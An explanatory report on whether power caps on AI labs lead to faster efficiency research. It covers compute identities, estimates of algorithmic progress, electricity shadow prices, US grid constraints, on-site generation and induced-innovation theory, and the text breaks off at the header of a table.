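# Whether electricity scarcity induces faster efficiency research at AI labs

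## What efficiency means for an AI lab, and how fast it already improves

AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind make their models by running enormous numbers of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, and the electricity this requires has grown quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, estimated that all the AI chips the major manufacturers had sold as of 2025 would together need about 30 gigawatts. The power required to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). Companies building data centres have run into a shortage of grid connections.

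A lab that cannot get more electricity might set its researchers to getting more capability out of each megawatt. This expectation combines three claims. The first is that a power cap redirects research, so that people who would have worked on larger models or new products work on efficiency instead. The second is that the cap makes capability per megawatt rise faster than it otherwise would have. The third and strongest is that the extra gains make up for the missing power, leaving the lab as capable as it would have been without the cap. Each claim can be true without the next being true. A lab could move half its researchers to efficiency work and find few improvements, or find many and still fall behind a rival with twice the electricity.

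In this argument, a power cap is a limit on the megawatts a lab can draw. The lab cannot raise this limit by paying more within the period considered, so a high electricity price alone is not a power cap.

### From megawatts to capability

The number of operations a lab can spend on training follows from an identity:

training operations = (site power × time ÷ facility overhead) × operations per joule × utilisation

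The bracket gives the energy that reaches the AI chips. How much capability the lab gets for its operations depends on its methods, which adds a second line:

effective compute = training operations × algorithmic efficiency

Facility overhead is the power the whole site draws divided by the power the AI chips draw. The difference between the two goes to cooling, electrical losses, network switches, and the ordinary processors and memory beside the AI chips in each server. Data-centre engineers and server designers work on reducing it.

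Hardware efficiency, measured in operations per joule, depends mostly on chip designers at Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures nearly all leading AI chips. Most labs buy or rent these firms' chips.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a training run achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and the engineers who split a model across thousands of chips try to shorten that wait. Overhead and utilisation together determine systems efficiency, the share of power and chip capacity that goes to useful model computation.

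Algorithmic efficiency is capability per operation, and improving it is the job of model researchers. It has no natural unit, but if a new method reaches the same capability with half the operations, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. The gain can come from better architecture, training procedures or data, which is why Epoch AI's *AI software progress* uses the broader term "software".

Labs also use energy to run their trained models for customers and staff, which engineers call inference. A typical chatbot reply takes around 10¹⁴ operations, about a trillionth of a leading training run, but there are very many replies. The same identity applies to inference, but the weak point is different. Inference depends heavily on the speed of memory and of the links between chips, so peak arithmetic is a poor guide to it. Epoch AI's *AI chips* (2026) puts the yearly growth in capacity for agentic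 inference, meaning models carrying out long tasks, at 4.6×, against 2.6× for raw computing capacity. Under a power cap, training and inference draw on the same limited supply, so a saving in one frees power for the other.

### A 100-megawatt site for 90 days

Suppose a site draws 100 MW for 90 days. Epoch AI estimates a site's total power by multiplying the power its AI chips draw by three overheads, based mainly on Nvidia's specifications for its GB200 systems: 1.53 for everything else in the servers, 1.14 for computing equipment outside them, and 1.4 for cooling and electrical losses. The product is 2.44, so the chips receive about 41 MW. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts Nvidia's H100 chip at up to 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule in 16-bit arithmetic. Utilisation of 40 per cent is an illustrative assumption.

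| Step | Factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Energy drawn by the site | 100 MW × 7.8 million seconds | 7.8 × 10¹⁴ joules (216 GWh) |
| Energy reaching the AI chips | ÷ 2.44 | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ joules |
| Operations at the chips' peak rate | × 1.4 × 10¹² per joule | 4.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Training operations | × 0.40 | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Effective compute, if methods are 3× better than a year earlier | × 3 | 5.4 × 10²⁶, in last year's operations |

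Ostrovsky puts a recent leading training run at around 10²⁶ operations, so a site of this size could complete one in a season. The H100 dates from 2022, and with chips twice as efficient, the site would perform 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations on the same power. However, the final training run accounted for less than a quarter of spending on research computing at OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Experiments and abandoned models accounted for the rest.

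Halving the power cuts training operations to 0.9 × 10²⁶. The lab can make up the difference by training for 180 days, because a cap on megawatts limits the rate at which it can use energy, not the total, but the model would then be three months late. To finish on time, the lab needs a factor of two from the other terms in the identity.

Reducing power overhead and raising utilisation can together improve efficiency by at most about sixfold from this starting point. Getting every watt to the chips would give a 2.44× gain, and raising utilisation from 40 to 100 per cent would give another 2.5×. Neither limit can be reached, because chips need cooling, memory and network links. Chip design and algorithms have no such fixed ceiling, so any lasting answer to a cap on electricity has to come mostly from them.

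### The trend in chips and buildings

Improving the buildings can save little more energy. The large savings of the past came from moving computers out of badly run server rooms and into modern data centres, and Mytton points out in *AI data center energy in 2026* that the large AI labs start in modern data centres. Mytton expects future savings from better chips and model architectures, higher utilisation, better scheduling and more efficient inference.

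A fair estimate is that AI chips gain 30 to 40 per cent in operations per joule each year. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the gain at roughly 40 per cent, which doubles efficiency in two years and matches Epoch AI's 2024 finding. But the 2026 overview also mentions a doubling time of 2.7 years, which is 29 per cent a year, and a threefold gain between Nvidia's A100 of 2020 and its B200 of 2024, which is 32 per cent a year. Part of the past gain came from using less precise numbers. Halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's speed, and developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which leaves little or no room to go further.

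Demand has grown faster than efficiency. Since mid-2024 the record for power capacity in a single data centre has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international scientific review, puts growth in training compute for the largest models at about 5× a year. In the identity, a doubling of power and a 40 per cent gain in chip efficiency account for 2.8× of that. The rest has to come from longer runs, lower precision and better utilisation, or from the figures covering different periods. Growth in power is the largest single contributor, and a cap on power would remove it.

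### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers infer it from the computing power that models of different dates needed to reach the same level.

The usual reference point is a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, who studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computing power needed to reach a fixed performance in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). Efficiency therefore improved 2.7× a year, which later writers round to 3×.

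Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many benchmarks to place models on a single scale. Its main method gave 6× a year, and two alternatives gave 10× and 20×. In February 2026 Anson Ho, who worked on both papers, reviewed the field for Epoch AI and settled on about 10× a year for all training, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 50×. Ho called the evidence "pretty shoddy". Labs often do not disclose how much computing power a model took, benchmarks saturate too soon to show a long trend, and the statistical models rest on doubtful assumptions. One of Ho's papers assumed that every lab has equally good software at any given date. Parker Whitfill, a researcher who has made similar estimates, objected that without this assumption the growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

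The highest well-known estimate comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For each of a series of capability levels on a widely used index, Scher found the models that had reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them over time. A weighted average of the slopes for 2023 to 2025 implied that the compute needed fell by about 60× a year, while the median slope gave 16×. Each line rests on a handful of models, and one implies a gain of 30,000× a year, which Ho counts against the whole approach. Scher's overall forecast for the coming year is lower, at 20×, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 200×.

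Much of the gap between the 3× and 60× estimates arises because they measure different kinds of progress. Scher measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability level falls after somebody has first reached it. Frontier progress is how much further the leading lab can get with a given amount of compute because its methods have improved. Catching up is easier because followers know the level can be reached, and they can use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. Whoever trains the small model does save compute, but the 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train the large one. Distillation also can't take a lab to a level that no model has yet reached. Shah, a research scientist at Google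 DeepMind who debated the estimate with Scher, agreed that 3× is too low for catch-up progress.

A leading lab under a power cap needs frontier progress to keep advancing, and the catch-up figures overstate how much it can expect. Frontier progress is also harder to measure than catch-up progress, because it depends on comparing this year's results with what last year's methods would have achieved with this year's computing power, and nobody can run that comparison after the fact.

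### Where the gains come from

If efficiency improved 10× a year, it would have risen about a million-fold between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two models' algorithms are, and suspects that most of the gain came from better data: filtered text, synthetic text and material written for particular tasks. Some of the rest may come from methods that help more as computing power grows, so larger training runs look like better algorithms in the statistics.

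Steven Byrnes goes further in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm have added up to less than 10× since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. This excludes the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data. Byrnes treats data separately and gives no figure for its yearly effect. He acknowledges that he has never trained a large language model.

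Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress ran at about 4× a year. Byrnes also suspects that such figures count some gains twice. In his hypothetical example, a lab with 60 per cent utilisation buys more chips, the added traffic between them cuts utilisation to 40 per cent, and engineers bring it back to 60. The engineers may record a 1.5× gain, but multiplying that gain by the growth in computing power would count it twice, since utilisation ended where it began. The identity counts each improvement under only one term, which in this case is utilisation.

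Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less seven years later. He roughly estimates that cheaper hardware contributed 6×, the learning algorithm 5×, systems work 2.5× and data 8×, though only the total is measured. If the split is right, the algorithm and data together contributed 40×, or about 1.7× a year. That is well below the headline figures, but nanochat is a very small model and misses the gains that appear only in large ones.

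Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the inference price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by 5× to 10× a year. They then adjusted for falling hardware prices and looked only at models that anyone can download and run, where competition keeps profit margins thin. The remaining decline was about 3× a year, which they attribute to algorithms. Byrnes accepts that number and thinks distillation explains most of it.

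*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates of efficiency growth to get 2.5× a year. It gives half the weight to the inference estimate and divides the rest equally among the 2024 pretraining estimate, a similar one for image recognition, and one that excludes every gain whose size depends on scale. That last estimate is only 9 per cent a year. The estimates differ by an order of magnitude, so the pooled figure depends heavily on the weights.

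Two labs have recently published data on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Such first-hand figures from frontier labs are rare, but a falling loss curve reflects larger training runs as well as better methods. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov (2026) compared downloadable reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well, and found that newer ones still gained capability about half as fast as the best such models overall. An estimate based on pretraining alone, such as the 3× figure of 2024, therefore misses a good part of recent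 progress.

### What would count as faster

Efficiency rises every year with or without a cap, so a capped lab that reports a threefold gain may have done no better than usual. Suppose a lab's power had been doubling each year until a cap froze it. The lab would then lose one doubling of effective compute a year relative to its old path. To make up the loss through algorithms alone, it would have to find one more doubling a year than it would have found anyway. How large an acceleration that is depends on the ordinary rate of efficiency improvement, and estimates of that rate differ.

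| Estimate of the ordinary rate | Gain per year | Gain needed under the freeze | Speed-up, in doublings per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, from nanochat | 1.7× | 3.4× | 2.3 times as fast |
| Tadepalli, pooled | 2.5× | 5× | 1.8 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 6× | 1.6 times |
| Epoch AI, 2026 review | 10× | 20× | 1.3 times |

To compensate, a capped lab would need to speed up its efficiency research only modestly if progress is already very fast, but would need to more than double its usual pace if progress is slow. The table also makes the capped lab's task look easier than it is, because it assumes that efficiency would keep improving at the ordinary rate even if the lab's computing power stopped growing.

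A smaller effect would be hard to detect. A power cap that raised the yearly gain from 3× to 4× would speed up research meaningfully, but both figures fall within an interval of 2× to 50×. The rate also changes without a cap. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index of model capabilities began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when labs turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. If a power cap had taken effect that spring, it would have looked like the cause of the faster progress.

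## When electricity is scarce: a higher price and a binding cap

A higher electricity price and a power cap give a lab different incentives. If only the price rises, the lab can still run as many chips as it likes, but it pays more for each megawatt-hour. A cap limits how much power the lab can use, even if the price stays the same. The cap is binding if the lab would use more power without it, so a cap of 2 GW binds a lab that would otherwise use 3 GW but not one that needs only 1.5 GW. When a cap binds, an extra megawatt is worth more to the lab than its market price. Economists call this value the shadow price.

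### The electricity bill of a 1 GW site

A site that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours (MWh). At an illustrative price of $60 per MWh, the bill is $526 million.

The rest of the site costs far more than its electricity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. In a separate cost model, Epoch AI spreads capital costs over the life of the equipment, adds running costs, and estimates a total of $8.5 billion a year for a 1 GW site in the United States. It assumes that electricity costs $83 per MWh, the site runs at 71 per cent of capacity on average, and cooling and electrical losses add 14 per cent. Those inputs imply an annual electricity bill of about $590 million, or 7 per cent of the total.

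Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the yearly cost of the site by 6 or 7 per cent. The life of the hardware matters much more, since Epoch AI's total is $13 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* puts the yearly electricity bill at $1.3 billion if the price is $150 per MWh, and even that would be only about 14 per cent of the total cost. A lab that can buy as much power as it wants therefore has little reason to redirect research when the price goes up.

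### What one more megawatt is worth

Under a cap, the lab loses whatever it would have earned with the missing power. OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), reported in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that the company had about 1.9 GW of computing capacity and more than $20 billion in annualised revenue in 2025. This is about $10 billion per gigawatt, the same ratio as in 2023 and 2024.

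Analysts at SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on chips and data centres, give much higher figures for new capacity. In *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) estimate that OpenAI or Anthropic can earn over $100 billion a year per gigawatt by selling access to their models to software developers, who pay by the amount of text processed. They also report that labs pay up to $50 billion a year to rent a gigawatt of chips in a large cluster that is available soon. The ordinary rent is about $12 billion.

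Subtracting all non-electricity costs from these sums gives the most a lab would pay for the electricity. The first row below uses Epoch AI's costs, and the other two use the ordinary rent.

| Basis of the estimate | Revenue or rent per GW-year | Costs other than electricity | Left over for electricity | Shadow price per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's average revenue | $10 billion | $8 billion | $2 billion | $230 |
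| Rent for a large cluster available soon | $50 billion | $11.5 billion | $38.5 billion | $4,400 |
| Sales to software developers | $100 billion | $11.5 billion | $88.5 billion | $10,100 |

The range is wide because the rows measure different things. OpenAI's average covers all its computing, including research and free users. The highest figure comes from a simulation of a cluster selling at current prices, but a lab that added many gigawatts would have to cut its prices to sell the output. All three rows assume the lab can get chips at normal cost. If it already owns chips that sit idle for lack of power, it has already spent that money, and OpenAI's average revenue alone implies more than $1,100 per MWh.

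Suppose engineers cut the energy a 1 GW site needs for the same work by 10 per cent. The lab would save $53 million a year at $60 per MWh, or $105 million at $120. Under a binding cap, the saving would free 100 MW that the lab could not otherwise get, worth between $200 million and $8.9 billion a year on the figures above. That is about four to 170 times the value of the saving at $60 per MWh without a cap.

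The effect on algorithmic efficiency is smaller, because labs have a strong reason to pursue it anyway. A method that needs 10 per cent fewer operations saves chips and buildings as well as electricity, worth about $850 million a year for a 1 GW site even where power is plentiful. Under a cap, the lab would use the freed capacity to serve more customers. At OpenAI's average revenue per gigawatt, that would bring in $1 billion a year, less than a fifth more than the savings without a cap. At the highest estimate, it would bring in $10 billion.

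### Whether power binds in late 2026

The American grid has almost no spare capacity. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) compares dependable supply in each region with peak demand plus the reserves that regulators require. It finds that headroom was close to zero in June 2026 and forecasts that it will turn negative by 2027. PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, fell about 6.5 GW short of its reliability requirement in its auction for 2027/28 supply. The country adds roughly 15 GW of dependable capacity a year, while the same report forecasts that data centres alone will add 21 GW of demand in 2026. New gas plants cannot close the gap quickly, because turbines and their large transformers now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months.

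Grid connections are also slow. The median power plant waited less than 20 months to join the grid in 2005 and 55 months by 2023, according to *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026). In Texas, developers request tens of gigawatts for data centres every month, but barely more than one gigawatt was approved in the year to late 2025, a figure that OODA Loop's *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* takes from SemiAnalysis. *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) cites a Bloomberg finding that only a third of the 12 GW of data-centre campuses planned for 2026 were under construction.

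Many people in the industry describe power as the limit. Gillett quotes Mark Zuckerberg, who said Meta would build bigger clusters "if we could get the energy to do it", and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who expects every future data centre to be short of power. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that American AI would need at least 50 GW by 2028 and warned that the energy system was not equipped for such growth. *The Rise of "Watt's Law"*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls power "the significant binding constraint". But companies that want faster permits have a reason to stress the shortage. Friar said only that more computing capacity would have brought OpenAI more revenue, which leaves open whether chips or electricity were missing.

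However, Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Growth since then supports their view. The record for power at a single site has kept doubling every ten months, and the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The SemiAnalysis team that found the grid nearly full also thinks headlines about delayed data centres are often overblown. Its forecast of 21 GW for 2026 is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's count, though the forecast covers all American data centres and Bloomberg counted only campuses planned for that year. No fixed ceiling on the industry's total power has stopped this growth.

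Gillett takes the middle position that the United States has enough electricity but cannot get it to the data centres. Academics interviewed in Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck* agree that the problem is where and when electricity is available. Spare output at a power plant elsewhere doesn't help a lab that is waiting for a connection. But a shortage caused by delivery might end sooner than one caused by too little generation, because regulators can change the rules of a connection queue faster than companies can build power plants. In June 2026 federal regulators allowed PJM to open an accelerated track in which studies of new power plants take about ten months.

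Chips could also run out first. A lab with powered buildings but no chips would gain nothing from another megawatt, so its shadow price for electricity would be zero. Horton calls the supply of chips a "very big" if, while the Live Science article treats chips as something money can buy. Company accounts do not show whether power or chips are the limit. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) reports that revenue at Microsoft's cloud business grew 48 per cent in the year to the September quarter of 2026, while capital spending was $45.2 billion against a forecast of more than $50 billion. Either late power or late chips could explain the shortfall in spending.

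The prices companies pay for power plants are better evidence, because a power plant is useless to a company that lacks chips. SemiAnalysis counts 75 GW of firm orders for generating equipment at AI data centres. Its analysts Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros argue in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (2026) that it makes sense for a lab to pay twice as much, or accept 30 per cent lower efficiency, to get power sooner.

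Electricity supply is probably a binding cap in particular places, for a year or more at a time. A utility may promise a developer 500 MW for 2027 and later move the date to 2029. The developer then faces a binding cap for those two years, because paying the utility more will not bring the date forward. Each lab's total supply keeps growing, but more slowly than the lab would like.

### Ways around the cap

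A lab short of grid power has options besides looking for more efficient models or running more chips at lower speed. The most popular is to burn gas on site. Holbrook and colleagues put the cost of a power plant for a 1 GW data centre at about $5 billion. OpenAI was about to open a 1.4 GW campus in Texas in September 2026 that runs on more than five hundred gas engines and has no grid connection. Even so, only about 3 GW of American data-centre capacity will run on its own generators by the end of 2026, a small part of what companies have ordered.

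A power plant can take a long time to start running after its equipment is ordered, because it also needs finance, an air permit, a gas pipeline and skilled workers. Lenders want a signed customer before they lend, but customers want a credible timetable before they sign, and the developer cannot offer one until it has paid deposits on equipment. Permits can take a year or more even in the fastest states. xAI dealt with the permit delay by putting the power plant for its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, just across the border in Mississippi, which let the turbines run for up to 12 months as temporary units without an air permit. In March 2026, Mississippi approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant.

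Horton doubts that private power networks can work at gigawatt scale, because they need made-to-order high-voltage transformers that have recently taken five years or more to arrive. The xAI plant is a counterexample. It grew from about 495 MW in February 2026 to more than 1.2 GW in July, according to Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos. But one company's success does not show that the whole industry can get transformers at once.

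Companies short of power can also relocate. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), but grid limits, permits and political opposition are becoming tighter constraints there, while Gulf states offer energy and capital. Higher bids may not overcome local opposition. Gillin (2026), in *The hard physics and complex economics of AI's insatiable hunger for power*, cites a poll in which three-quarters of Americans opposed new data centres in their communities, and New York state has put a moratorium on them. Companies can still move to another state or take over former cryptocurrency mines, which already have large grid connections. They could also split a training run between sites. Epoch AI has sketched a 10 GW run across a dozen locations thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to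 build multi-gigawatt sites first.

Flexible contracts let a data centre join a crowded grid if it agrees to use less power at times. In June 2026 the board of ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, approved rules under which a 1,000 MW site with its own new generators, for example, could connect if it never takes more than 100 MW from the grid. A site without generators can also connect at full size if it lets ERCOT reduce its use when the lines are overloaded, say from 150 MW to 100 MW. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think such flexibility could free tens of gigawatts nationally, but expect commercial and regulatory obstacles to slow it down. AI labs have become better suited to these contracts because they now tolerate more interruptions. Meta aims for only 99 per cent availability at many of its own AI data centres, which have no backup generators.

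Finally, a lab can rent capacity from a company that already has power. SpaceX sells computing capacity to Anthropic and Google on contracts they can cancel with 90 days' notice. It can deliver large clusters in three to five months and charges $30 million to $50 million per megawatt a year. Renting lifts the cap for one lab but leaves less capacity for other users unless the seller builds more.

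None of these measures takes much of a model researcher's time, so a lab can pursue them alongside efficiency research, but they lower the payoff from that research. If the $5 billion power plant costs 13 per cent of its price each year, the rate Epoch AI applies to data-centre buildings, its capital cost is about $74 per MWh before fuel. Once a lab can get power on those terms, an extra megawatt is worth no more to it than the cost of generating one, however high the shadow price was during the wait.

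### How long the cap lasts

The expected length of a cap matters because research takes time to pay off. Suppose an efficiency project takes one year and then saves energy of equal value each year until the cap ends. The lab collects one year of benefits under a two-year cap and nine years under a ten-year cap. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the project is worth about six times as much under the longer cap.

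The difference shrinks if better methods soon replace the one the lab has found. If the value of the saving halves each year, the longer cap makes the project worth only about 1.8 times as much. The difference is greater for a new chip. A chip that takes three years to design and manufacture earns nothing extra from a two-year cap, because the extra power arrives before the chip is ready. A short cap therefore favours quick software improvements and does little to encourage new hardware.

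Labs in late 2026 have reason to expect the cap on their electricity to be short-lived. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect few new gas plants on the grid before 2028, but developers who order their own generators mostly ask for power in 2027 or 2028. Those who wait for a grid connection see their dates slip towards 2030. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* also distinguishes a severe near-term shortage from the electricity sector's slower-moving problems.

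Horton argues that the shortage could last longer because manufacturers who remember an earlier collapse in demand are wary of building factories for a boom that may end. American companies added more than 200 GW of power plants between 2000 and 2005, then demand disappeared, and the transformer maker ABB closed facilities and cut a tenth of its transformer staff. Without new factories, the waits will continue. A lab that shares Horton's view has more reason to start long research projects than one that expects its turbines in 18 months.

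### A deliberate cap: cap-and-trade for AI

A government could also set a cap deliberately and announce how long it will last. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose one modelled on emissions trading. A public body would give large AI companies free yearly allowances of power for inference. Companies could sell spare allowances, save them for later years or buy more, and would pay harsh penalties for exceeding what they hold. The scheme would exclude training, because Bornstein and Bedi fear that a cap on all computing would damage research. The allowances would be free so that companies do not move abroad to avoid paying for them, which Bornstein and Bedi call "AI leakage".

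In their model, a company chooses the number of operations *x* that maximises

u(x) = −x⁻ᵏ − ax

The first term is the model's error, which falls as the company uses more operations, at a rate set by *k*. The second is the cost, at a constant *a* per operation. The best number of operations is x* = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). If the company must also give up an allowance worth *b* for each operation, this becomes x* = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)), which is always smaller. With k = 1 and both *a* and *b* at 0.01, use falls from 10 units to about 7.1. A company that receives enough free allowances can still be better off than without the scheme, because it sells the surplus.

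The number of allowances does not appear in the formula for x*. It affects only how many each company buys or sells, so companies respond to the allowance price exactly as they would to a tax of the same size. In a working cap-and-trade market, the price would rise until total use matched the supply of allowances, and would reveal the shadow price of power. Bornstein and Bedi instead take *b* as given and assume that it is above zero, which guarantees their result that companies use fewer operations.

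The allocation rule also makes the cap loose. Each company's allowance is its recent number of operations multiplied by a benchmark for watts per operation and an adjustment factor that is normally 1. A company that matches the benchmark therefore gets enough power to repeat its recent operations, and a company that grows gets more in later years. A strict benchmark puts pressure on companies with inefficient chips or cooling, but total power can keep rising.

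The same rule gives little lasting reward for better algorithms. A lab that halves the operations it needs to answer its customers can sell its spare allowances at first, but its allocation shrinks as the lower operation count enters its record. An allocation based on the number of answers, or a fixed total sold at auction, would avoid this problem.

The model also leaves out research. It treats efficiency and the value of *k* as fixed numbers that companies cannot improve by spending money, so the theorem predicts that they will do less computing but does not address whether they will invent better methods. Bornstein and Bedi's evidence that a shortage leads to invention comes from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, not from the model.

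## What induced-innovation theory predicts under a power cap

The induced-innovation hypothesis goes back to the British economist John Hicks, who argued in 1932 that when one input becomes more expensive relative to the others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Hicks wanted to explain why most inventions seemed to save labour. He reasoned that capital in Europe had grown faster than the workforce for several centuries, which made labour relatively more expensive. The hypothesis implies that an AI lab short of electricity will look for methods that use less of it.

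Later economists objected that a profit-seeking firm wants to cut any cost, not only the cost of the expensive input. *The Direction of Technological Change* (Rosenberg, 1969) quotes W. E. G. Salter's 1960 version of this objection. Salter argued that when wages rise, an employer welcomes any advance that lowers total cost and has no reason to concentrate on saving labour. In a competitive market, firms buy each input until the last unit adds as much to the value of output as it costs, so no input is expensive relative to what it adds. On this view, Hicks had confused invention with substitution, in which a firm uses more machines and fewer workers but invents nothing.

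Fellner (1962), in *Does the Market Direct the Relative Factor-Saving Effects of Technological Progress?*, limited the objection to markets where nobody rations inputs to individual firms. A binding power cap is a form of rationing, so saving a dollar's worth of electricity helps a lab more than saving a dollar's worth of something it can freely buy.

A capped lab therefore has a reason to favour electricity savings, but the reason may be weak. A method that saves 1 per cent of a lab's electricity is worth 1 per cent of its megawatts multiplied by the value of each megawatt. A cap raises that value but reduces the number of megawatts, so the method could be worth more or less than it would be without the cap.

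### The price effect and the market-size effect

Daron Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002) builds a general theory around these two effects. The price effect favours research on the scarce input, because each unit of it is worth more. The market-size effect favours research on the abundant input, because there is more of it to improve. Which effect is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), a measure of how easily one input can replace another. When σ is near zero, production needs the inputs in fixed proportions.

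For an AI lab, let the inputs be chips *K* and electricity *E*, and multiply each by its own technology level, *A_K* and *A_E*. A standard formula for output is

Y = [(A_K·K)^((σ−1)/σ) + (A_E·E)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The product A_E·E is the lab's effective electricity. One more unit of it adds (Y / A_E·E)^(1/σ) to output. A 1 per cent improvement in *A_E* provides 1 per cent more effective electricity, so its return is proportional to that expression multiplied by A_E·E. The return to improving *A_K* has the same form. Dividing the return for electricity by the return for chips gives

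relative return = (A_E·E / A_K·K)^(−1/σ) × (A_E·E / A_K·K) = (A_E·E / A_K·K)^((σ−1)/σ)

In the middle expression, the first factor is the price effect and the second is the market-size effect. If a cap halves *E* and nothing else changes, the relative return changes as follows.

| σ | Price effect | Market-size effect | Relative return to improving electricity's technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | × 16 | × 0.5 | × 8 |
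| 0.5 | × 4 | × 0.5 | × 2 |
| 1 | × 2 | × 0.5 | unchanged |
| 2 | × 1.41 | × 0.5 | × 0.71 |
| 4 | × 1.19 | × 0.5 | × 0.59 |

If the elasticity of substitution between electricity and chips (σ) is 0.5, halving the lab's electricity doubles the return to getting more from each unit of electricity, relative to the return to improving the chips. If σ is above 1, the cut raises the relative return to improving the chips instead, because the lab can easily replace the missing electricity with chips.

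For chips and electricity, σ is very probably below 1. A lab can save some power by running more chips at lower speed, but no number of chips will compute without electricity. This is an inference from how the equipment works, not a measured elasticity. If it is right, a cap redirects research towards using electricity more efficiently, at least while the lab keeps its chips. A lab that can cancel chip orders will reduce *K* as well, which moves the ratio of chips to electricity back towards its old value and weakens the effect.

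The result applies to improvements that specifically save electricity, such as chips that perform more operations per joule or buildings that need less cooling. A better algorithm saves chips as well as power, so it raises both *A_K* and *A_E*. When electricity is scarce, a lab has reason to prefer such an algorithm to an equally large saving of electricity alone only because the algorithm also saves chips. That advantage shrinks as σ falls below 1 and power gets scarcer, so the theory predicts some shift from general algorithmic research to work on saving power.

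### When scarcity speeds research up

A lab can shift its research towards saving electricity and still make slower progress overall. Acemoglu (2010) treats the speed of innovation separately from its direction in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* The paper starts from the historian H. J. Habakkuk's claim that scarce labour made American industry advance faster than British industry in the nineteenth century. Most standard growth models predict the opposite, since a smaller workforce leaves fewer people to use each new machine.

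In Acemoglu's model, somebody chooses a technology level θ. Output is G(L, θ), where *L* is the number of workers, and reaching θ costs C(θ). Other inputs stay fixed. The best choice is the point at which one more step of research adds as much to output as it costs:

∂G/∂θ = C′(θ)

A smaller workforce does not change the cost of research, so it affects the best choice of θ only through ∂G/∂θ, the output that a further step of research adds. If that step adds more output when there are fewer workers, the best θ rises. The order of differentiation makes no difference, so the change in ∂G/∂θ from adding a worker equals the change in ∂G/∂L from raising θ. ∂G/∂L is the marginal product of labour, the output that one more worker would add. Labour scarcity therefore encourages innovation if innovation lowers the marginal product of labour, and discourages it if innovation raises that product.

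For a power cap to induce innovation, better technology must make another megawatt less valuable. The equivalent in labor is a robot that does a worker's job, which lowers what another worker would add. A better hand tool raises what another worker would add, so a firm with fewer workers has less use for better hand tools.

Acemoglu applies the condition to the same kind of two-input formula. When technology multiplies labour and doubling both inputs doubles output, labour scarcity speeds up innovation only if labour's share of the two inputs' combined income is below 1 − σ. The table below applies this to electricity, with σ at 0.5 and effective chips fixed at 100 units. Each row has half the electricity of the row above.

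| Effective electricity | Output | Gain from 1% better electricity technology | Gain from 1% better chip technology | Gain from a 1% better algorithm |
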